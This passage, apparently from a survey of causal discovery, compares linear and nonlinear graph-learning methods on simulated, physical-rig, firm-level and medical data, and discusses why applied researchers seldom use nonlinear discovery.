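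Yi and colleagues ran a similar study of 12 methods, with more attention to NOTEARS and its successors. The table shows the average number of errors on graphs of 10 variables with 2,000 observations. The starting data were linear for linear NOTEARS and nonlinear for the other two methods, with normal noise in every case.

| What changed | Linear NOTEARS | CAM | Nonlinear NOTEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
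| Nothing | 1.5 | 4.7 | 12.4 |
| Effects that cancel | 2.7 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| Hidden common causes | 8.5 | 10.4 | 17.0 |
| Each observation depends on the last | 12.2 | 12.5 | 17.0 |
| Measurement error | 12.5 | 13.9 | 16.5 |
| Variables rescaled to variance one | 18.0 | 4.7 | 16.1 |
| Curved data for the linear method, linear data for the others | 19.0 | 17.8 | 5.9 |

Apart from rescaling, the wrong shape of effect harmed linear NOTEARS and CAM the most, followed by measurement error. In the last row, nonlinear NOTEARS became more accurate on linear data, so a nonlinear method seems to be the safer choice. Yi and colleagues conclude that methods of this type are robust to everything except rescaling.

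That exception probably explains much of the result. The linear data in the last row still had their original variances, which any method that minimizes squared residuals can use to find the causal order. CAM couldn't use the variances because its score doesn't depend on the units, and without that information linear data with normal noise identify only the equivalence class. A second experiment supports this explanation. On data that Yi and colleagues generated with small neural networks, rescaling raised nonlinear NOTEARS's errors from 8.1 to 18.2, while CAM's stayed at 12.4.

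Neither linear nor nonlinear methods were consistently more robust. The linear method failed on nonlinear relationships, CAM failed on linear ones, and the method that seemed to handle both benefited from the variances. The error counts are also lower than they are likely to be in practice, because both studies chose the settings that worked best on each dataset, which requires knowing the true graph.

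### Faster and more accurate search

By October 2026 the best nonlinear methods could handle far larger problems. Suhr, Xu and Vreeken compared four families of methods and introduced their own method, SPADE, in *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability–Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026). They rescaled all variables to variance one before running any method. Their first test used smooth random curves, normal noise and no hidden common causes, so the data met the assumptions of additive noise models.

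They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a method's arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that it finds. A perfect graph scores 1. These are the averages for 100 variables and 2,500 observations:

| Method | Approach | F1 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE, normal-noise version | Search over orders | 0.78 | 2 seconds |
| TOPIC | Search over orders | 0.73 | 11 minutes |
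| CauScale | Pretrained network | 0.66 | 7 seconds |
| SDCD | Continuous optimization | 0.62 | 3 minutes |
| Nonlinear NOTEARS | Continuous optimization | 0.57 | 2.9 hours |
| DAS | Derivatives of the log density | 0.51 | 18 minutes |
| AVICI | Pretrained network | 0.17 | 83 seconds |

In total, 99 percent of the arrows SPADE drew were correct, but it found only 64 percent of the true ones. It scores orders much as CAM does, but it is fast because it computes the necessary sums over the data once and reuses them in every regression. With 800 variables, it finished in 99 seconds, while TOPIC took 12.5 hours. It could process 160,000 observations of 100 variables in seconds.

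The favorable findings about derivative-based methods may not hold for large graphs. DAS, one of these methods, scored 0.67 with 25 variables but only 0.42 with 200, because the derivatives of a density get harder to estimate as the number of variables grows. Montagna and colleagues' main results came from graphs of 20 variables.

Suhr and colleagues also investigated why continuous optimization lagged behind. They stopped three such methods at several points during training and checked whether the curves learned so far fitted the true graph better than 1,000 random graphs. None of the three reliably passed this easy test. An additive spline regression, fitted separately to each graph, consistently ranked the true graph first, even though it left out interactions present in the data. The data therefore contained enough information to distinguish the true graph from the random ones, and the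 optimization had probably settled on a poor solution.

A broader test used 480 datasets with 20 or 50 variables, several kinds of noise and many interactions. A version of SPADE that doesn't assume normal noise averaged 0.75, and TOPIC averaged 0.62. The normal-noise version was weaker when the noise wasn't normal, as expected from the problems with normal scoring. Researchers who test their own method may favor it unintentionally, but Suhr and colleagues took reasonable precautions by fixing SPADE's settings in advance and using the default or published settings for its competitors wherever they could.

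### Pretrained discovery networks

AVICI and CauScale are pretrained networks that predict a whole causal graph. Their accuracy, like that of the pretrained networks that estimate effects, depends on how closely new data resemble their training examples.

With 100 variables, CauScale was better than any other method at finding which variables are connected. Its F1 score for connections, regardless of direction, was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for SPADE. But nearly a quarter of the arrows it drew between truly connected variables pointed the wrong way. CauScale also became less accurate as the number of observations grew, although more data should make a statistical method more accurate. Suhr and colleagues suspect the cause is a mismatch with its training data.

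AVICI drew very few arrows. With 25 variables, 95 percent of its arrows were correct, but it found only 30 percent of the true ones. With 100 variables, it found 10 percent.

These networks are especially likely to exploit accidental patterns in simulations, because their training rewards anything that helps predict the graph. Ormaniec and colleagues tested a version of AVICI trained on data with ordinary rescaling. It did worse on internally rescaled data, which suggests it had learned to use the rising correlations.

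### A light tunnel and a protein network

Physical test rigs provide real measurements, and researchers know the true graph from how the device was built. Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann built the Causal Chambers for this purpose, including a tunnel fitted with lights and sensors. Suhr and colleagues used 10,000 observations of 23 variables from the tunnel, with 39 true arrows between them.

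SPADE and SDCD were about equally accurate, scoring 0.50 and 0.49, but SPADE took about one second and SDCD almost nine minutes. CauScale scored 0.27. Drawing 39 arrows at random would score about 0.08, so the better methods clearly found real structure. But a method would score 0.50 if, for example, half the arrows it drew were wrong and it missed half the true ones. The test covered one device in one configuration, and Suhr and colleagues repeated it only by resampling the same observations.

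SPADE was also tested on a well-known dataset of 853 observations of 11 signaling proteins in cells, where it was among the three most accurate methods but not the best. The reference graph is a consensus among biologists, so an apparent error by a method could instead be an error in the graph.

### Corporate actions at 2,901 firms

Economic data are further from the ideal. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) followed 2,901 American public companies over 31 quarters, from 2018 to 2025. They recorded 71 types of corporate action, such as taking on debt or completing an acquisition, and 11 items from financial statements, such as revenue and equity. Three annotators judged whether each action directly affects each item, and an expert helped resolve disagreements. The final labels were 222 direct pairs, 429 not direct and 130 uncertain.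 The uncertain pairs were not scored.

The main score is how often a method ranks an item that an action directly affects, according to the labels, above one that it doesn't directly affect, so guessing gives 0.5. The simplest baseline was cross-correlation, which correlates an action with each item one to four quarters later within each firm and averages the correlations over the firms.

| Method | Same action, different items | Same item, different actions |
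|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.643 |
| LiNGAM for repeated measurements | 0.700 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ (PC for time series) | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Linear Granger test | 0.620 | 0.579 |
| Nonlinear NOTEARS for time series | 0.575 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD (neural network) | 0.541 | 0.482 |
| Linear NOTEARS for time series | 0.528 | 0.501 |

The Granger test checks whether an action improves predictions of an item beyond what past values alone predict. Jonnalagedda and colleagues reported each method's best result over a range of settings, using the labels to choose the best setting. PCMCI+ was too slow for a full search, so it was limited to conditioning on at most two variables at a time.

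Cross-correlation scored higher than every discovery method in the first column, but even its score there overstates how much it learned from the data. The annotators considered some items much easier to affect than others. For example, they labeled only 2 of 66 pairs involving other comprehensive income as direct, so a rule that always ranks this item last does well for almost any action. Scoring each pair only by how often other actions directly affect the same item, without any financial data, gives 0.860.

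The second column compares different actions on the same item, which removes this advantage. Cross-correlation still has the highest score, but its confidence interval (0.585 to 0.698) overlaps with the Granger test's (0.528 to 0.630). It is safer to conclude that the discovery methods did not improve on a simple correlation than that the correlation was far better.

Part of the difficulty came from the data. The typical action occurred in only 0.7 percent of firm-quarters. To estimate how many occurrences are needed, Jonnalagedda and colleagues added artificial effects of a tenth of a standard deviation to the real data and checked whether a simple test detected them. The test needed about 750 occurrences of an action to detect the effect 80 percent of the time, and 40 of the 71 actions had fewer. Extreme values dominated many of the financial items. The typical action also shared its quarter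 with another action 89 percent of the time.

If the expert graph is correct and complete, an action that doesn't directly affect an item should no longer predict it once the item's direct causes are held fixed. In a further experiment, Jonnalagedda and colleagues took the variables to hold fixed from the expert graph, instead of using a discovery method to find them. This should have made direct and indirect effects easier to separate, but the score for income and cash-flow items fell from 0.647 to 0.533. Between 64 and 83 percent of the associations that should have disappeared were still there, depending on how the researchers had transformed the data.

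When Jonnalagedda and colleagues replaced the linear regressions with a flexible method based on decision trees, supplying the direct causes still lowered the score, from 0.682 to 0.587. Nonlinearity was therefore not the main reason for the remaining associations. Hidden common causes or arrows missing from the expert graph could explain them.

### What an expert's graph can establish

The annotators judged whether an accounting mechanism exists, not how large its effect is. An effect can be real in principle but too small to find in any available dataset, so a method can lose points for leaving it out even when that is reasonable given the data. Whether an effect counts as "direct" also depends on which variables the panel includes. An effect that runs through the number of employees counts as direct because the panel has no employment variable.

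All three annotators agreed on 347 of the 429 pairs labeled not direct, but on only 95 of the 222 labeled direct, so the arrows are the least certain part of the reference graph. But label errors alone probably don't explain the poor results. A simple comparison of firms that took an action with firms that didn't scored 0.658 on all pairs and 0.647 on the unanimous ones. The score was only about 0.54 when Jonnalagedda and colleagues shifted the dates of the actions by five quarters or more, so the data do contain some information about the labels.

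### Why one test succeeds and another fails

SPADE's high scores and the poor results on the firms are compatible, because the two studies addressed different questions with very different data. The simulated data had only continuous variables, independent observations and no hidden common causes. The firm data have rare yes-or-no actions, values that persist from quarter to quarter and probably many hidden common causes. The light tunnel data lie in between, since they are real measurements of a system that its builders understand. The scores on them also fall in between, as far as they can be compared.

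The methods also had no opportunity to use curvature to find the direction of an effect in the firm data, because only changes after an action counted as possible effects. They still had to separate direct effects from indirect ones and from associations due to common causes, and most of the nonlinear theory assumes that there are no hidden common causes. The study didn't test SPADE or CAM on the firms, so it doesn't show how well they would have done, though the data violate their assumptions too.

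The success of cross-correlation does not show that correlation is a good general method for finding graphs. In the three-variable chain, X1 and X3 correlate at 0.58 although no arrow connects them. A method that draws an arrow between every strongly correlated pair would add a false one here. PC would avoid this error by holding X2 fixed. With the firms, however, holding variables fixed made the ranking worse, even when experts chose the variables.

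## Why applied researchers seldom use nonlinear discovery

The best count of how often applied researchers use causal discovery comes from medicine. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research*, searched six databases up to May 2025 and found 72 medical studies that applied a discovery algorithm. They excluded 201 other articles that were mainly about methods, so even in biomedical databases, methods articles outnumbered applications by almost three to one. The table shows which methods the 72 studies used, and some used more than one.

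| Type of method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Constraint-based, such as PC | 38 |
| Score-based, such as GES | 19 |
| Hybrid of these two | 14 |
| Continuous optimization, such as NOTEARS | 9 |
| Based on the form of the equations, such as LiNGAM | 5 |

Three of the five studies in the last row used versions of LiNGAM, which assumes linear relationships. Only one used a method the review lists as an additive noise model.

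The other rows don't show how many analyses were linear, because the review doesn't record which independence test or score each study used. Five studies used BCCD, a Bayesian relative of PC. *Structural equation modeling to explore putative causal factors for chronic fatigue*, which applied BCCD to survivors of childhood cancer, lists linearity and normality among its assumptions. But many medical variables are categorical, and researchers can use a chi-square test for those, which compares counts and doesn't assume linearity.

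According to the review's table, 50 of the 72 studies reported no validation of their graphs, 10 had experts review the graph, and 4 tested it on an independent dataset. Researchers also rarely measure how far their data depart from a method's assumptions. Jonnalagedda and colleagues point out that a practitioner with poor results therefore can't tell which violation matters, or whether a better method would have helped.

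The pattern is similar in software engineering. *Causal Reasoning in Software Quality Assurance* (2024) found 38 papers that used discovery algorithms, 44.1 percent of those it reviewed. It reports shares of 26.5 percent for constraint-based methods and 8.2 percent for methods based on the form of the equations. Researchers who used the latter chose LiNGAM because it always gives arrows a direction. Most papers in the review took their graphs from experts.

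### Most studies need one effect

Health researchers who draw a causal graph usually want to know which variables to control for. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health articles from 1999 to 2017 that used causal graphs. In 89 percent of them, the researchers went on to fit a regression with several variables. The typical published graph had 12 variables.

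A researcher who wants to estimate one effect among twelve variables can ignore most of the 66 pairs of variables. Suppose ten of the variables precede the treatment and include every confounder, and there are no hidden common causes. Controlling for all ten then removes the confounding, whatever the causal arrows among them. Those ten variables form 45 of the 66 pairs, so a discovery algorithm would mostly be working out arrows the researcher doesn't need.

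Researchers often know the direction of the remaining arrows too. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 causal graphs that researchers had used to choose control variables. Sixty of the 65 graphs from observational studies came from cohort studies, which follow people over time. If researchers record a treatment in 2010 and a death in 2015, they already know which came first and don't need to infer the direction from a nonlinear relationship.

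Some medical questions are about the direction of causation. *Toward a causal model of chronic back pain* (Huie, Vashisht and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of patients who avoid activity because they fear pain. A common theory holds that this avoidance weakens the body and prolongs the pain, but the pain could instead cause the avoidance. Treatments based on the theory have had mixed success at best. An additive noise model addresses this kind of question, but questionnaire data suit it poorly. A pain score that stops at 10 compresses the noise among the worst-affected patients, so the noise may not be additive in either direction.

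### Subject knowledge and its limits

Ankan and Textor (2025) observe in *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery* that many researchers construct graphs by hand, and that algorithms are hard to use partly because their results tend to contradict what experts know. This explains why researchers prefer their own graphs, but it doesn't show that those graphs are right. In Deng and Du's sample, 70 percent of the graphs were published with no indication of evidence for their arrows. In 54 percent of cases, the researchers' control variables differed from those their own graph implied, because they left out confounders, added other variables, or both. None of the 234 articles in Tennant and colleagues' review reported testing the graph against the data.

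Hand-drawn graphs also become unwieldy when a condition has many possible causes. Huie and colleagues argue that a graph of everything that might contribute to back pain would be too complicated to be very useful, so they recommend discovery algorithms.

One case study compared algorithms with experts on a question whose answer is known. In the Coronary Drug Project, a heart disease trial, patients who took their placebo pills regularly died less often than those who didn't. Placebos contain no active drug, so the true effect should be zero and the difference should come from confounding. In *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?*, Gururaghavendran and Murray (2024) played the role of novices and used four discovery algorithms, in 17 combinations of algorithm and settings, to choose control variables from 39 patient characteristics.

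Only about half of the resulting analyses were compatible with an effect of zero. When the researchers also adjusted for changes during the trial, the algorithms' choices left more bias than the trial experts' choices did. Gururaghavendran and Murray advise people who don't know the algorithms in detail to use them only with an expert. The algorithms that relied on independence tests used chi-square tests, so an assumption of linearity was probably not the problem.

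Ankan and Textor propose using independence tests to find pairs of variables where an arrow is missing or superfluous, and having a person decide which way each new arrow points. In their simulations, this outperformed purely data-driven discovery once the person chose the right direction in at least two out of three cases. An expert should easily reach that accuracy. The original additive noise method was slightly below it, at 63 percent on real pairs, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

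### Hidden common causes

Unmeasured confounding was the most common problem in the medical studies, raised in 32 of the 72. This concern seems to have influenced the choice of algorithm. Nineteen studies used fast causal inference (FCI) or its hybrid version, while nine used PC.

FCI extends PC to allow for hidden common causes. In the earlier example, PC returned definite arrows from a scholarship lottery to schooling, from ability to schooling, and from schooling to wages. FCI marks the first two as uncertain, because a hidden common cause could explain each of those relationships instead. But it keeps the arrow from schooling to wages, because if a hidden variable affected both, the lottery and wages would be related when schooling is held fixed, and they aren't.

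Most nonlinear methods that direct every arrow assume that no such hidden variables exist. A medical researcher who chooses FCI over an additive noise model therefore accepts a vaguer answer in return for a weaker assumption, which is often reasonable. Maeda and Shimizu's method for curved effects also leaves some pairs undetermined in return for a weaker assumption, but it doesn't appear among the 72 studies.

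### No confidence interval for a graph

A regression gives an effect with a standard error, whereas most discovery algorithms return only a graph. Researchers can resample the data many times, run the algorithm on each sample, and count how often each arrow appears. The fatigue study kept new arrows that appeared in more than half of its samples, and notes that a 75 percent threshold would have admitted fewer.

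Combining the samples can also produce an impossible graph. Suppose an algorithm returns each of these graphs in a third of the samples:

```
A --> B --> C
B --> C --> A
C --> A --> B
```

None of the resampled graphs contains a cycle, but the arrows from A to B, B to C and C to A each appear in two thirds of the samples, so a majority rule keeps all three and creates a cycle. Gururaghavendran and Murray often got cycles when they combined resampled graphs, so they controlled for every variable that appeared as a possible cause of either pill-taking or death in at least one sample.

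Resampling also can't detect a false assumption. In the earlier example where a slight curve led LiNGAM to reverse an arrow, a large enough dataset would give the same wrong arrow in nearly every resample. Bayesian methods can assign probabilities to whole graphs, which is more informative, but those probabilities depend on the assumed model too.

### Software and tutorials

Linear tests are a common default in discovery software. *Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) presents a program that uses Fisher's test of partial correlation unless the user chooses another. The paper explains that this can be sensible because the test detects linear relationships well with fewer than 200 observations, while kernel tests need more than 500. Among the medical studies, 21 of 72 reported that their samples were too small.

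Beginners' guides give linear models similar prominence. *A guide to bayesian networks software for structure and parameter learning* (Canonaco, Gaudillo and colleagues, 2025) states that most applications assume either categorical variables or normally distributed variables with linear effects, and gives partial correlation as its example of a test for continuous data.

A reader who follows the tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) can end up with a linear model without considering whether the effects are curved. The tutorial recommends choosing an algorithm by the distribution of the data, the likelihood of hidden confounders and the need to include prior knowledge. It doesn't list the shape of the effects, although it mentions elsewhere that nonlinear versions exist. For its main example, a survey of 9,227 students about bullying, it selects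 LiNGAM because most of the variables aren't normally distributed and because LiNGAM returns a single graph. But curved effects can also make variables non-normal, so non-normality doesn't establish that a linear model is suitable.

A lack of software no longer explains why applied researchers seldom use nonlinear discovery. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an online platform that offers kernel tests, additive noise models, post-nonlinear models and Maeda and Shimizu's method without requiring users to write code. AI agents on the platform explain the options but can't add arrows to the graph or choose their direction. Zheng and colleagues argue that the harder part is knowing which variables to include, which assumptions are plausible and how to read an incomplete graph. Their own demonstration, on about 20,000 responses to a personality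 questionnaire, uses two methods designed for linear models with hidden variables.

### Training, reviewers and practitioners' accounts

Some introductions to causal discovery don't mention that a nonlinear relationship can reveal the direction of an effect. The *Causal Discovery* section of an online data analysis textbook lists PC, GES and FCI as the key algorithms. Huie and colleagues tell clinicians that discovery algorithms fall broadly into two categories, constraint-based and score-based.

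The evidence about reviewers is weaker. Tennant and colleagues suggest that researchers withhold their causal graphs partly because they fear criticism and get little encouragement from journals, editors and reviewers. Their conjecture concerns causal graphs in general. Reviewers would plausibly be even more skeptical of an unfamiliar algorithm, but none of these reviews measured reviewers' attitudes.

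Practitioners' accounts are anecdotal and may overrepresent bad experiences. The data scientist Roni Kobrosly (2024) argues that analyzing a table of data without knowing what it represents or how it arose has almost no practical value. In an online discussion, one analyst described trying discovery methods on personal and public datasets, finding the results unstable, and mostly giving up. An academic who works on causal inference replied that the few discovery seminars they had attended presented theory without applications, applications that worked badly, or applications that may have worked but took a team several years. None of these complaints is specifically about linearity, so a better nonlinear method might not have changed these practitioners' minds.

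### Cell biology and Earth science

*The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2025) describes fields that use discovery more seriously, including cell biology. Researchers there already think in terms of networks and can run experiments on a very large scale. Gene-editing tools let them disable one gene at a time and measure the activity of thousands of others in each cell. One dataset that discovery researchers use covers 310,385 cells, 8,552 genes and 1,158 different interventions.

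These experiments provide the information about direction that observational data lack. If disabling gene A changes the activity of gene B, but disabling B leaves A unchanged, then A affects B and not the reverse. Nonlinear methods still help describe how strongly B responds at different levels of A. Most applications cover fewer than a hundred genes, but a few recent nonlinear methods can handle thousands, some by using the fact that genes work in groups.

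The assumptions remain doubtful even here, because genes affect each other through proteins that most of these datasets don't measure, feedback loops are common, and an edited gene may stay partly active. Brouillard and colleagues also note that researchers have mainly used the largest of these datasets to predict the effects of disabling genes without first learning a graph.

Earth scientists can't experiment on the climate, but they have long records of temperature, pressure and rainfall, and physical theory to check results against. They mostly use time-series methods such as PCMCI, a relative of PC that can use either linear or nonlinear tests. Because causes precede their effects, the order of events shows the direction of any effect that takes longer than the interval between measurements.

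Earth scientists have also found uses that don't require a perfect graph. Some use discovery to select the inputs of a prediction model, and can then check whether its forecasts improve. Others apply the same algorithm to observation-based data and to simulations from several climate models, then compare the graphs. A climate model whose graph differs sharply from the one based on observations may misrepresent some process, even if neither graph reliably shows what causes what. According to Brouillard and colleagues, Earth scientists prefer these uses partly because it is easy to come up with a physical explanation for almost any graph.

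### Does practice lag behind the theory?

Many statisticians think that theory and practice in causal inference are disconnected. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), an article on a dozen open problems in the field, describes such a disconnect in every one and calls for better software, diagnostics and guidance. *Mental health progress requires causal diagnostic nosology and scalable causal discovery* argues that psychiatry needs causal discovery. The tutorials that never address whether effects are curved, and the 50 medical studies without validation, support this view.

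Alternatively, the theory may address a question that applied researchers rarely ask, since most practitioners arguably want to predict what an intervention will do. Methods research also gives some support to this view. Brouillard and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on causal discovery from major machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. Every paper that used simulated data compared the estimated graph with the true one, but only 9 percent checked whether the method could predict the effects of new interventions. Among papers whose real data included interventions, 89 percent did not use them for this check.

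The second view better explains why additive noise models are rarely used. They are most useful when a researcher has continuous data, no time order, no experiment and no serious worry about hidden common causes, and few applied studies meet all of these conditions. Even the fields that have adopted discovery get most of their information about causal direction from time order or interventions.

The first view is more convincing for independence tests. A researcher who already runs PC or FCI on continuous data has to choose a test, and a kernel test requires neither additive noise nor any new assumption about hidden variables, though it needs more data and computing time. With several thousand observations and a moderate number of variables, there is little reason not to run both a linear test and a kernel test and see which arrows change.
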